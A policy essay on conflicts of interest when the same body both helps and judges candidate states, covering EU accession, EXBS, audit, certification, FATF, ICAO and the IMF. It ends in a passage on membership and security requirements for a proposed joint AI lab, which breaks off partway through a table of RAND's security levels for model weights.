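Suppose a twinning adviser has spent 18 months in the licensing office of the candidate state whose manufacturer wanted to export a milling machine. The adviser drafted the office's procedure for checking buyers, and the Commission now wants to know whether the office is ready. If it asks the adviser, the adviser will be judging their own work. People who write a procedure tend to check whether staff follow it and are less likely to notice what it leaves out. An adviser who forgot about brokers when drafting the procedure will probably forget about them again when assessing the office.

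The adviser's employers also want the project to look successful. The home ministry may have to repay the grant if the project doesn't achieve its mandatory results, and the officials in Brussels who chose the project will soon ask for money for the next one. None of them has to lie to make the project look good, because the evidence about most licensing offices is mixed and an official can choose the more favorable of two defensible ratings.

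After 18 months the adviser also knows the staff personally, and may give a hard-working clerk the benefit of the doubt over a badly checked application. But if the director has ignored the adviser's advice for a year, the adviser may judge the office more harshly than a stranger would.

Even a perfectly fair adviser may have poor information, because the candidate's officials know that advisers can report to the EU. If a clerk admits that nobody reads the technical descriptions, the office might get an engineer, or the country might get a bad mark. If the clerk keeps quiet, the assessor overrates the office and the adviser never fixes the problem.

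### What an inspector would miss

An outside inspector usually sees an office for only a few days, after it has had time to prepare. American auditors heard in 2002 that local officers used some expensive detection machines only when American delegations visited. An adviser who worked at the border post every day would have noticed the machines standing idle, which an inspector visiting with one of those delegations would have missed.

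The adviser may also be in the room when a minister's aide phones about a favoured exporter's licence, and such calls leave no trace in the files. The adviser can often tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to meet the standard. If the licensing office gets the engineer it needed and still approves every application, a shortage of staff was not the main problem.

This knowledge helps the assessor only if the adviser passes it on frankly, but the adviser has the reasons for leniency described above. An institution can still take evidence from the adviser and have someone else decide. The Commission and the State Department have mostly done both the advising and the assessing themselves.

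### The Commission's two roles

The Commission plans and pays for most of the EU's help to candidates. It also publishes a yearly report on each candidate and recommends whether to open or close negotiations. The Council decides unanimously on the basis of these reports, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans*, which adds that the reports are useful for designing the next round of aid. A weakness identified in one year's report can therefore lead to an aid project, and the Commission may have to judge the result in a later report.

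The reports do not systematically link a country's progress, or lack of it, to particular EU projects. This gives the Commission less opportunity to advertise its aid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the Commission is more lenient in the areas where it has spent the most.

The Commission also took on more of the planning on 4 November 2026, when it set out one-year "indicative roadmaps" for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*, 2026). Next autumn it will presumably judge how well the four governments followed the roadmaps it wrote.

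The European Commission does not seem to see a conflict between helping candidates and judging them. In its 2025 communication on enlargement, it promises to help candidates prepare, says they will advance on merit, and says it is convinced they belong in the EU. An assessor with that conviction can still be strict about when a country joins, but would find it harder to conclude that a government will never meet the standard.

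### Peer reviews and screening

Helping candidates and judging them come closest in TAIEX, the instrument for short expert visits. In 2023 it held 952 events, 480 of them for countries that want to join the EU, according to the European Commission's *TAIEX & Twinning Highlights*. Much of this was ordinary help, such as a workshop for Albania's school for judges on designing entry exams. But TAIEX also organised 37 peer reviews that year, in which visiting experts assess how well a candidate handles a subject such as state aid or organised crime.

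TAIEX also organises all the meetings for screening, the detailed examination of a candidate's laws and preparations that begins accession negotiations. Screening Albania and North Macedonia took 167 meetings and ended in December 2023. More than 1,000 experts from the Commission and 2,000 from the two countries took part.

A European Commission guide for experts lists peer reviews among the types of assistance that TAIEX offers, and defines them as "assessment missions initiated by EU services". A candidate's ministry can ask for a workshop, but the Commission decides when to hold a peer review, so local officials should be able to tell which kind of visit they are getting.

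It is an incomplete guide, because Commission officials can also request ordinary TAIEX events to serve the EU's own policy needs. The European Commission's *Follow-up Action Plan of the Evaluation of the TAIEX Instrument* records that outside evaluators welcomed this option. They also found that nobody had updated the document describing TAIEX's purposes, although TAIEX's work had changed a great deal, and they recommended a new strategy setting out what TAIEX is for. The Commission accepted this recommendation only in part and replied that such a document would have no legal validity.

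An official in Tirana could attend a friendly workshop in March and face a peer review in June, both organised by the same unit in Brussels. A cautious official would say less at the workshop. How often this happens is unknown, because the evaluation's recommendations deal with other matters, such as speed, application forms and publicity.

The experts are a partial safeguard against bias because they are normally serving officials from member states. A Finnish customs officer gains nothing if the Commission's projects in Albania look successful, but would have more to gain if the Finnish customs service were running one of them. Screening leaves less room for leniency than peer review because much of it consists of comparing one legal text with another, which anybody can repeat.

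### Two tests for bias

*Political Bias or Fair Play?* (Bachmann 2017), a dissertation at the Free University of Berlin, is the most direct test of the Commission's fairness. It compares the Commission's reports on the rule of law in Croatia and Turkey from 2005 to 2012 with two outside assessments, one by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, and the other from Germany's Bertelsmann Transformation Index. Bachmann converted all three to a common scale and compared them on judicial independence, court efficiency, crime, and rights and liberties. Bachmann also interviewed experts and read internal Commission documents.

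The three assessments mostly agreed, which Bachmann counts as evidence against political bias. However, they were less independent than expected, because they relied on largely the same sources and on each other. If an analyst at Freedom House reads the Commission's report before scoring Croatia, the two scores may agree even where the Commission was wrong. The agreement therefore makes gross bias unlikely but doesn't rule out mild bias.

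The comparison also could not isolate the effect of aid, because Croatia and Turkey both received EU money throughout the period. Bachmann nevertheless recommended that the Commission stop being both the assessor of candidates and the distributor of their funds, because such arrangements lead people to suspect bias. The other recommendations were to publish the method with a checklist for each criterion, and to give member states and candidates fewer chances to influence the reports informally.

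*Discrepancies in European Union Pre-accession Evaluations* (2020), a study from Uppsala University, compared two rankings of Albania and North Macedonia on the EU's political criteria in 2014 and 2017, one based on the Commission's reports and the other on independent indices. Some of the evidence suggested that the Commission had favoured Albania and been too hard on North Macedonia, but other results were inconclusive.

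The EU allocated €134 million to the rule of law in Albania for 2014 to 2020 and €57 million in North Macedonia, according to figures in the auditors' report. This fits the idea that the Commission judges a candidate more kindly where it has invested more, but two countries are far too few to establish it. The Commission had other reasons to treat them differently, and the study does not connect its finding to aid.

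Some critics attribute the bias to politics rather than aid. Popova argues in *The transforming role of the European Commission in the EU integration process* that the Commission follows a discretionary policy while claiming to judge candidates strictly on their merits. If Popova is right, moving the aid budget to another institution would not make the reports much fairer, because the Commission would still want some candidates to join sooner than others.

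### When member states disagree

The Commission has repeatedly been more favourable to a candidate than the member states were. In one of two cases the Court of Auditors describes, from 2020, the Commission was very critical of Serbia but judged that its progress on the rule of law was in balance with the rest of the negotiations. The Council concluded that Serbia had not met the conditions for opening a new chapter. The auditors found no guidance on how to judge this balance.

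In the other case, Albania, the Commission recommended opening negotiations in April 2018 and attached no extra conditions. Two months later the Council demanded action in five areas before talks could open. The Commission reported significant progress in May 2019 and repeated its recommendation, but the Council put off the decision twice more and agreed only in March 2020.

In *European Commission country reports need more consistency in assessing democratic institutions*, Subotic and Pavkovic (2023), two researchers at the European Policy Centre in Belgrade, saw a growing rift between the Commission and the Council. They noted that the Council often disagrees with the Commission's positive verdicts. The pattern continued in Serbia's case. In 2025 the Commission stood by its earlier view that Serbia had met the criteria for opening another group of chapters, according to EUpravo zato, a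 Serbian news site.

Serbia and Albania were also the two largest recipients of EU rule-of-law money in the region, which raises the suspicion that aid biased the Commission in their favour. But its disagreements with member states don't show who was right, because member states may have seen faults the Commission overlooked or had their own reasons for delay. North Macedonia received much less of this money. Dabrowski and Louro (2026) found in *Progress made by EU candidate countries on accession-related reforms* that its talks have stalled even though it scores well in the Commission's reports. The combination of a favourable Commission and reluctant member states therefore also occurs outside the countries that get the most aid.

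The Commission has also criticised institutions it funded, which a funder determined to protect its investment would probably not have done. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, it gave about €18.8 million in direct grants to the council that oversees judges and prosecutors. It then concluded that the council lacked ambition, and reported in 2020 that the authorities and the judiciary had done nothing about the most important reforms. In January 2021 it made part of the council's next grant depend on how well the council used the first part.

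The Court of Auditors relied partly on the Commission's own reports when it concluded that two decades of support had brought limited progress. Those reports found no progress on freedom of expression in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro or Serbia since 2015. The Commission also has a reason to be strict. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said she did not want to be remembered for letting "Trojan horses" into the EU, according to the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation.

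There is better evidence that the Commission presents its aid in a flattering light. The European Commission's *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022), a response to the auditors, began by welcoming their finding that EU aid had contributed to reforms, although their main conclusion was that it had done little for fundamental reforms. The Commission's headline also mentioned that serious problems remained, so the difference was one of emphasis. The Commission also writes the country reports, where it has plenty of opportunities for the same kind of emphasis.

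### What stands between a kind report and a bad admission

Independent monitors check some EU projects while they are running. They do not have to rely on an adviser's own account, but they cannot force anyone to act on their findings. In 2017 they told the team behind an anti-corruption twinning project in Albania that it had no proper way of measuring whether the institutions were becoming more capable. The team ignored the advice, and in 2019 the monitors found the same fault. The auditors later could not tell what the project had achieved. Nobody has shown that this failure to measure results made the Commission's report on Albania too favourable.

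The Court of Auditors is a stronger check because it does not run the aid. But it examines only a few programmes at a time and usually reports after the money has been spent. It audits the EU's spending and has no part in deciding whether a candidate is ready.

The member states' vote is the last check before admission. They can reject a Commission recommendation, as they did with Serbia and Albania, and each has a veto, so one lenient report is unlikely to bring an unready state into the EU. The veto is less effective as a check on the report's accuracy. A government can use it in a quarrel with the candidate that has nothing to do with readiness, which is partly why Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, suggests majority voting. Member states also depend heavily on the Commission for information, and a government that doubts a report may have no other detailed account of the candidate's licensing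 office.

If member states ignore good reports often enough, candidates will stop believing that reform brings membership closer. The auditors warned that disagreement between the Commission and the Council weakens the incentive to reform. An assessor that everyone trusted would help even if the present one is perfectly fair, because member states would find it harder to dismiss the trusted assessor's findings.

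The Commission wants future accession treaties to add a further check after admission, with safeguards that would make new members maintain their progress on democracy and the rule of law. The Hanns Seidel Foundation describes this as admitting them "on probation". Member states began discussing the clauses in October 2026, especially for Montenegro, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that Montenegro could close its last chapters by the end of the year if member states agree.

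Safeguards reduce the harm from a mistaken admission when that harm is gradual and reversible. The EU could suspend some of a new member's benefits if its courts deteriorated, but it could not undo the leak of a secret document.

### The State Department's two roles

EXBS puts even more of the work in one department. The State Department chooses the partners, pays for the help and decides when a country graduates. Its advisers abroad send monthly reports to the office that runs the program. According to the White House, managers recommend withholding or redirecting money when a host country shows a lack of commitment. The department therefore has to judge its partners' commitment while helping them.

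The department had an incentive to judge candidates generously, because it measured its success by how many graduated. The University of Georgia's assessments were a partial safeguard, but the department also used them to plan its aid and to show that the aid worked.

The department's reporting on its graduation target was careless at best. In a later progress note, the White House describes the target as doubling the number of "EXBS program countries", not the number that met the standards, and says EXBS exceeded it by 200 percent because it had "added 12 countries to the program". Twelve was also the number of graduates, so the phrase probably refers to countries that had finished the program. Read literally, it means that countries joining the program counted toward a target for countries qualifying to leave it. An independent body checking the figures would probably have asked which meaning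 was correct.

The State Department can also put pressure on the countries it helps, and decides on some American sanctions against those who spread weapons technology. A customs chief who tells an EXBS adviser about a diverted shipment is therefore telling the department that may later punish the exporter. This may be another reason many partners did not regularly report what their detectors found.

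Diplomacy could distort the judgment in the other direction. The department may want a partner's vote at the United Nations or its help with a war, and overlook a weak licensing office to get it. There seems to be no public case of this happening to an EXBS assessment, or of the department imposing sanctions over something an adviser learned, but most of the files that would reveal either are not public.

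A mistaken graduation also does less damage than a mistaken admission, because graduation gives the country no access to American secrets or technology. The State Department can therefore tolerate leniency that would be dangerous in a body whose members share everything.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured how often a helper passes a state that isn't ready, compared with a separate assessor. An example with invented numbers can still show what the answer depends on.

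Suppose four unready candidates apply to a body. An assessor that has no part in the aid passes 10 percent of unready states. An institution that both helps and assesses is more lenient and passes 30 percent. Aid makes two of the candidates ready. The expected number of wrongful admissions is the number of states still unready multiplied by the chance that each passes.

| Arrangement | States still unready | Chance that each passes | Expected wrongful admissions |
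|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, separate assessor | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Aid, same institution assesses | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Aid, separate assessor | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

Aid with a separate assessor gives the best result, but aid with a lenient assessor is worse than no aid. Although the aid halves the number of unready states, a lenient assessor is three times as likely to admit each one that remains.

Small changes can reverse that result. Combining the roles would lead to fewer wrongful admissions than giving no aid if the helping institution wrongly passed fewer than 20 percent of unready states. The same would be true if the aid made three candidates ready instead of two, since one unready state with a 30 percent chance of being wrongly passed gives an expected 0.3 wrongful admissions. In general, if aid makes a share *r* of the candidates ready, the helper wrongly passes a share *h* of unready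 states, and a separate assessor wrongly passes a share *s*, then combining the roles leads to fewer wrongful admissions than giving no aid when (1 − *r*) × *h* is less than *s*.

The table also assumes that each state applies only once. Suppose instead that the unready states reapply every year, that each decision is independent of the last, and that no more of them become ready. After five rounds, the arrangement without aid has let in about 1.64 unready states and the combined one 1.66. After six rounds the figures are 1.87 and 1.76, so giving no aid is now worse. If they keep applying, more unready states will eventually get in from a pool of four than from a pool of two, even with a stricter assessor. Aid with a separate assessor still lets in far fewer, at 0.94.

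The advantage of giving aid but leaving the assessment to a separate institution is harder to overturn. It could, for example, be overturned if the helper were the better judge. If the adviser's inside knowledge meant that the helping institution wrongly passed only 5 percent of unready states, it would admit 0.1 unready states on average, against 0.2 for the separate assessor. The helper's judgment could quite possibly be this much better where the standard depends on daily behaviour that an inspector cannot see. This is less likely where an inspector can test the standard directly, for example by sending a disguised crate through customs.

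The other way is for separation to make the aid much less effective, since candidates might ignore an adviser who has no influence over their admission. With the error rates in the table, this effect would have to be very large. Even if the separated aid made no candidate ready, the separate assessor would let in 0.4 unready states, compared with 0.6 under the combined arrangement. To do better, the combined institution would have to make at least three candidates ready. Separation might also improve the aid, because a clerk can be more honest with an adviser who has no say in the verdict.

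So far the example ignores ready states that an assessor wrongly refuses. A separate assessor may refuse more of them, since it knows less about how the office works and may be cautious. Suppose it refuses 20 percent of ready states and the combined institution refuses 5 percent. With two ready candidates, the separate assessor makes 0.4 wrongful refusals on average and the combined institution makes 0.1. The totals for both kinds of mistake are then nearly equal, at 0.6 for the separate assessor and 0.7 for the combined institution.

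With these numbers, separation is better if a wrongful admission does more than three quarters as much harm as a wrongful refusal. For a body that shares sensitive technology, a wrongful admission surely does much more harm, because a refused state can apply again the next year, but the theft of a design can't be undone.

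## How do other institutions separate helping from judging?

Accountants, certifiers and international organisations have had to decide whether people who help an organisation may also judge it. Financial audit has the strictest rules, which bar firms from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audit. At the other extreme, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) deliberately brings its advisers and assessors together. The difference probably depends largely on how easily a client can find another adviser. A listed company can choose from many consultancies, but a finance ministry that wants help with its tax system has far fewer options.

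### Financial audit

An auditor checks a company's accounts for shareholders and others who rely on them. Many audit firms also sell advice, and the accountants' international ethics code limits what they may sell to the companies they audit. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants tightened these limits in its *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), which describes the main danger as a "self-review threat", meaning that a firm may not properly evaluate its own earlier work when its audit team has to rely on it. A twinning adviser who assesses a procedure he or she wrote poses the same threat.

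Before advising a client it audits, a firm has to consider whether the results could affect the client's accounts, accounting records or internal controls over financial reporting, and whether the audit team will evaluate or rely on the advisers' work. If the firm values a client's factory, for example, both are true, because the value appears in the accounts and the auditors have to check it.

If an audit client is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company, the firm must refuse any work that might create a self-review threat. This applies even if the sums are small or separate staff would do the work, because IESBA considers no safeguard good enough. For other clients, the firm can use staff from outside the audit team or ask someone who took no part in the work to review it. If that is not enough, the firm must narrow the job, turn it down or give up the audit.

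IESBA makes one exception for public interest entities. Auditors who find a weakness during the audit may explain it to the client and recommend improvements, as long as the client's managers make the decisions.

The *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, a summary by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, also applies the ban to firms that sell or license technology if doing so amounts to a prohibited service. Under a similar rule, a donor that had supplied a ministry's licensing software might have to let someone else judge the licensing system.

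The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting. The act lists services that auditors may not provide to the public companies they audit, instead of setting a general test. According to a textbook on Pressbooks, these include keeping the client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets and acting as its internal auditor. Tax advice is not on the list, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, firms may sell it to an audit client if the client's audit committee approves.

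A list is easier to follow than a general test, but whoever writes it has to think of every harmful service in advance. IESBA believes no list can be complete, because business practices and technology keep changing.

It is hard to tell how much the American ban improved audits, because the same law also created a board to inspect audit firms and introduced rules on rotating audit partners, according to the text published by GovInfo. Any improvement after 2002 could have come from those changes. Even with the ban, auditors have another reason to be lenient, since the company they audit still pays them.

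### Certification

A certifier checks whether an organisation manages something, such as quality or information security, as an international standard requires. Certifiers must themselves follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under clause 5.2.5, quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021), a certifier "shall not offer or provide management system consultancy". The ban covers every part of the certifier's legal entity and also applies to a part of government that acts as a certifier.

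For certifiers, consultancy means taking part in setting up, running or maintaining a client's system, for example by writing its manuals or giving the client specific solutions. General training does not count, according to ACCREDIA (2019), the body that checks Italian certifiers. IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, notes that certifiers may also exchange information with their clients. Under the same rules, an export-control assessor could teach a course on how licensing offices usually check buyers, but could not write a candidate's checklist.

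The standard also provides for a two-year waiting period, for instance when a certifier has carried out a client's internal audits or has a relationship with the firm that advised the client. BSI, a large British certifier, will not certify an organisation within two years of any consultancy by a company in its group.

Individual auditors face a similar limit, which matters more in a field with few experts. According to European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), people who have advised a client may not take part in certifying it, normally for two years. They may certify other clients in the meantime, and the certifier can send another auditor to the client they advised.

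In response to a question, the group that maintains the standard said a former adviser could not audit a client, even if an uninvolved colleague always came along. But it allowed for other solutions in "areas of highly specialized competence where extremely few qualified auditors exist", provided the certifier first evaluates the risks in detail.

Certifiers have struggled to keep to these limits. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017) describes several certifiers that used freelance auditors, most of whom also worked as consultants. European Accreditation's *Question 33.15 Consultancy* (2017) describes a case in which one of a certifier's auditors was inspecting a company under the old version of a standard while another was advising the same company on the new one. These cases show that the two roles mix in practice, but not how many companies received undeserved certificates.

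The two-year period is also rather arbitrary, because an adviser's checklist may still be in use after three years, when the adviser would be free to assess it. IESBA's test deals with this better because it depends on whether auditors would have to evaluate their own firm's work, not on when the firm did it.

### Leaving the help to others

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It judges how well governments meet them and leaves most of the practical help to others, including the IMF.

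In a FATF "mutual evaluation", five or six experts, mostly from other members, examine a country's laws, visit its authorities and write a report for all the members to discuss. FATF (2022) places the burden of proof on the country, which has to show both that its laws exist and that its system works. FATF updated these procedures in October 2024 and has used them since its current round of evaluations began that year.

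FATF assessors must disclose any conflict of interest, but the rules for choosing them do not set a waiting period for people who have advised the country being assessed. FATF relies partly on a second group of experts, who review the draft report and come from different countries than the assessors. Its secretariat supports both the assessors and the country, and must do so impartially.

An expert from an institution that helps a country can still join the team assessing it. With the country's consent, FATF may invite someone from the IMF or the World Bank, who may already know the country through their institution's aid. Otherwise, an adviser's findings will probably reach the team only if the country passes them on.

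Using officials from other members keeps most aid donors' projects out of the evaluation, but it creates another reason for leniency. An official who writes a harsh report on another country may later have that country's experts evaluate the official's own government. The reviewers and the discussion among all members reduce this risk, since everyone else would have to accept a deal between two governments.

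### Shared offices in civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. It started with voluntary assessments in 1996 and sent the full reports only to the governments concerned. It found so many weaknesses that its members agreed in 1998 to set up a universal audit programme.

The 2011 edition of ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* provides for full disclosure of the final audit results so that governments can judge how well others supervise aviation. If a government does not deal with an immediate danger in time, ICAO warns all the other members. It also tells them if a government refuses to sign the agreement that allows audits.

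A section at ICAO's headquarters in Montreal runs the audits, and a separate bureau handles technical cooperation. Auditors must be independent of the activity they audit. But the regional offices do some of both jobs. They help governments write plans to correct their weaknesses, and they report areas of concern to the audit section. Their technical staff also lead or join the missions that check whether governments have carried out those plans. These missions also advise on what still needs fixing.

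An official who helped write a plan could therefore check its results, unless the general rule on independence keeps that official off the team. Two other safeguards limit the harm this could do. Headquarters must validate the mission's evidence before changing a country's score, and auditors work through standard questions. Each adverse finding must rest on at least one question that the country failed, so a colleague in Montreal can check the reasoning.

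ICAO does not try to stop information passing from its helpers to its auditors. All its offices contribute information to the audit programme, and the audit section considers current and planned aid projects when deciding which countries to visit. If a country makes no progress, ICAO can monitor it more closely, offer more help or re-examine the help it already gets.

Under ICAO's 2011 manual, governments could request an extra audit at their own expense. ICAO had released a fifth edition by December 2024, according to its *USOAP Report 2022-2024*, so the manual's details may have changed. For 2026 to 2028, ICAO plans to pay for the audit programme from its regular budget, other funds and voluntary contributions.

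### The IMF

The IMF regularly reviews every member's economy, a process it calls surveillance, and lends to members in difficulty. It also provides technical assistance and training to governments that ask for them, almost always free. By 2020 this help cost about $400 million a year, roughly a third of the IMF's administrative budget. Outside donors paid for about 55 percent of the help.

The IMF mostly assigns helping and judging to different departments. Specialists in taxation or banking deliver the help, while regional departments carry out surveillance and negotiate loans. But the regional departments also help decide which requests for assistance take priority, and since 2012 the IMF has given them a larger part in planning the help so that it fits better with surveillance and lending.

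The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office operates independently of IMF management. Its report *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022) concluded that bringing help and surveillance closer together had generally improved the IMF's work with its members, and in some countries had made its economic advice more detailed and relevant. The office recommended still closer integration, and the IMF called for the same in its next strategy review.

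The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that combining lending with expert advice could undermine the advice. In Moldova and Senegal, lending programmes weakened the governments' sense that the reforms were their own and compromised the experts' role as trusted advisers. The IMF had not explained in almost twenty years how its three roles support or obstruct each other.

Few governments seem to accept the help only to please the IMF. In the evaluators' survey, 9 percent of recipients said they had accepted it to maintain good relations, compared with 22 percent in an earlier IMF survey. The real figure could be higher, because some governments may not want to admit this motive. The IMF seldom reduced its help when a government made little use of it, partly because it wanted to stay involved in the country.

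None of this shows whether the IMF judges an economy more kindly after helping to run its tax office. The evaluators assessed the help and did not ask whether it biased the IMF's surveillance. Outsiders would also find this hard to investigate. The IMF publishes about 96 percent of its staff reports on countries' economies and lending programmes but only about 7 percent of its assistance reports, so outsiders can usually read its judgement of a country but not what its advisers found there.

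IMF staff worry that publishing advice would make advisers less frank. The evaluators replied that similar fears, raised before the IMF began publishing its surveillance reports, had turned out to have little merit. That precedent is encouraging, but an adviser inside a ministry depends more on its officials' trust than a visiting economist does. In 2022 the IMF compromised by moving towards publishing summaries of its most important advice unless the government objects within 20 days.

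### The arrangements compared

| | Who pays | Can the same people help and judge? | Do helpers' findings reach assessors? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of listed companies | The audited company | No, if their work might create a self-review threat | Mainly through the company's records | The auditor's opinion is |
| Certification | The organisation seeking a certificate | Not for the same client, normally for two years | Mainly through the client | The certificate usually is, but not the audit report |
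| FATF | Members supply most of the assessors; others fund most of the help | Possibly, but assessors must disclose conflicts | Through the country, or an IMF or World Bank expert on the team | Yes |
| ICAO | ICAO's budget and voluntary contributions; governments pay for extra audits they request | Regional staff do both kinds of work, but headquarters validates the results | Yes, all offices share information | Members receive full results |
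| IMF | The IMF pays for surveillance; donors pay for over half of the help | Both work for the IMF, but mostly in different departments | Yes, though some departments do this better than others | About 96 percent of country reports, but 7 percent of assistance reports |

### What separation costs

If helpers and assessors work for different institutions, a candidate has to host visits from both, and each visit takes officials away from their work, as the donors' workshops do. In 2010 a conference of ICAO's members wanted the organisation to share more confidential safety information with other bodies, to spare governments repeated audits and duplicated monitoring.

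Institutions can avoid some assessment visits by sharing results. When the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's financial sector, they need information on money laundering, and they can use FATF's main findings if it has evaluated the country recently. This works because all three recognise the same standard. If a donor taught its own version of export controls, its results would be less useful to an assessor who used a different one.

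The loss of knowledge is harder to fix. FATF aims to leave five to eleven years between evaluations of the same country, so its assessors may know little about what happened in the meantime. Even an adviser who keeps in touch by video can miss a great deal. When IMF advisers could not travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, informal contacts ended in some countries and officials became reluctant to share critical confidential information remotely.

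An adviser could give the assessor a written record. It should probably include facts about the system, shared with the candidate's knowledge, and leave out opinions about individuals. The assessor can check the date the office hired an engineer, for example. The adviser's opinion of the director is harder to check, and the director will be less open if the adviser is likely to pass that opinion on. Even with the record, the assessor would know less than the adviser.

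Separating help from judgment also takes up experts' time. Under FATF's 2022 draft rules, its largest members were expected to provide assessors at least nine times in each round of evaluations. The draft also mentioned a minimum of five, which it described as "a huge effort for smaller countries". FATF had not settled the numbers when it published the draft. Members that provided too few assessors would have to pay the cost of supplying them, but this would not produce more qualified assessors.

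The number of experts available to assess candidates depends on how broadly the rule separating advisers from assessors applies. Suppose only twelve people in the world know a subject well enough to advise or assess, and each of four candidates needs two advisers of its own. If advising one candidate bars a person from assessing any candidate, eight of the twelve are unavailable, and the remaining four have to carry out every assessment. If advisers are barred only from assessing the candidate they advised, as in certification, ten people are eligible to assess each candidate.

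Under the more flexible rule, two teams of advisers could assess each other's candidates, which would give both teams a reason to be lenient. The body could prevent such swaps by arranging the assessments in a ring, so that the first candidate's advisers assess the second candidate, the second's advisers assess the third, and so on back to the first.

### Rules for a small field

A limit on individuals would carry over best to a field with few experts. No one should assess a candidate they have advised within the past two years. Adding IESBA's test would extend the limit for as long as the candidate still relies on procedures the adviser wrote. This would exclude only a few people for each candidate, the ones with the most obvious reason to be lenient.

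A ban on institutions is much harder to apply. Suppose the twelve experts work for three institutes, with four at each. If each institute had to choose between advising and assessing, two would have to advise to supply the eight advisers, which again leaves four assessors. A better rule would exclude an institute only from assessing the candidates it has advised. Even if both of a candidate's advisers came from the same institute, eight people elsewhere could still assess that candidate. This rule would also address the risk that assessors protect a colleague's work.

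Distinguishing general training from specific advice would also be useful, because assessors could teach without losing their independence. An official on a course about control lists will probably ask about a real milling machine, and the trainer would need the discipline to explain how to read the list entry without classifying the machine.

Assessors should also be free to explain what is wrong and recommend improvements, as auditors may do and ICAO's missions already do. Otherwise, a candidate with no other source of expertise would fail without learning why. But assessors should not draft the new procedure, since someone will have to judge it at the next visit.

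Requiring assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, FATF's main rule for individuals, would achieve less on its own. In a field of twelve people, almost everyone will have worked with almost everyone else, so their disclosures would not help the body decide whom to exclude. FATF's use of reviewers from other countries is more promising. A reviewer needs less time than an assessor and can check the evidence without visiting the candidate, especially if the assessors have used standard questions like ICAO's.

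Sometimes the only person who understands a candidate's system is someone who helped build it. The guidance for certifiers allows an exception in such cases, but in a small field almost every case could look exceptional. Before granting an exception, the body could require a written reason and approval from someone outside the aid programme. It could also limit the former adviser to answering the assessors' technical questions and leave the verdict to people who have never advised that candidate.

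## What would a joint AI lab require of its members?

The existing members of a joint AI lab have to decide what a candidate must be able to do before anyone can help or judge it. The published proposals for such a lab detail votes, shares and founding members, but contain little about what a member's government would have to do to keep the lab's work secure. Technical standards written for AI companies cover much of what a member would need to do. The number of requirements depends mostly on whether the model weights ever enter the member's territory.

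### Who could join

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest rules for admitting later members. It is a plan for a European lab from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Later applicants could become full or partial members. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to the models that need the tightest security. Partial members could use cloud-based products and join non-sensitive research.

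Each applicant would deal mainly with one existing member, its "champion", before the members voted on admission. The idea comes from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes Singapore. A champion would probably learn more than anyone else about whether an applicant was unable or unwilling to meet the standard. But it might also want its applicant to succeed, much as a twinning adviser wants the project to look good. The members could reduce this bias by asking the champion for evidence and having it abstain from the vote.

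Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, takes Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model. AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Any other government could join by buying shares and accepting the rules, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. The draft treaty treats excluding a willing applicant as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. If that threshold applies to keeping an applicant out rather than letting it in, a state with weak security would get in unless two thirds of the votes were against it, whereas a single EU member can block a candidate from joining the EU.

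*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a plan that would give the United States far more control. The United States would lead a partnership of allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. Allies would share the cost and receive access to the models, but Washington would probably consult them without giving them a vote.

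*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, as a precedent for governing an AI lab, and also covers ways to prevent leaks. A related proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would make a joint lab the only place where anyone could develop or run very high-risk AI. A candidate refused membership would then lose much more, since it could not build such systems at home.

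Petropoulos and colleagues' membership rules, Forethought's draft treaty and Belfield's plan for the American partnership offer applicants no training, equipment or money. The published summary of Cass-Beggs and colleagues' paper does not mention such aid either. The omission makes sense for the founders, because MacAskill and Belfield mostly chose countries that already share intelligence with Washington or are part of the chip supply chain. It is a bigger gap for later applicants without that history.

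### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference for protecting model weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

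| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tightly controlled access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
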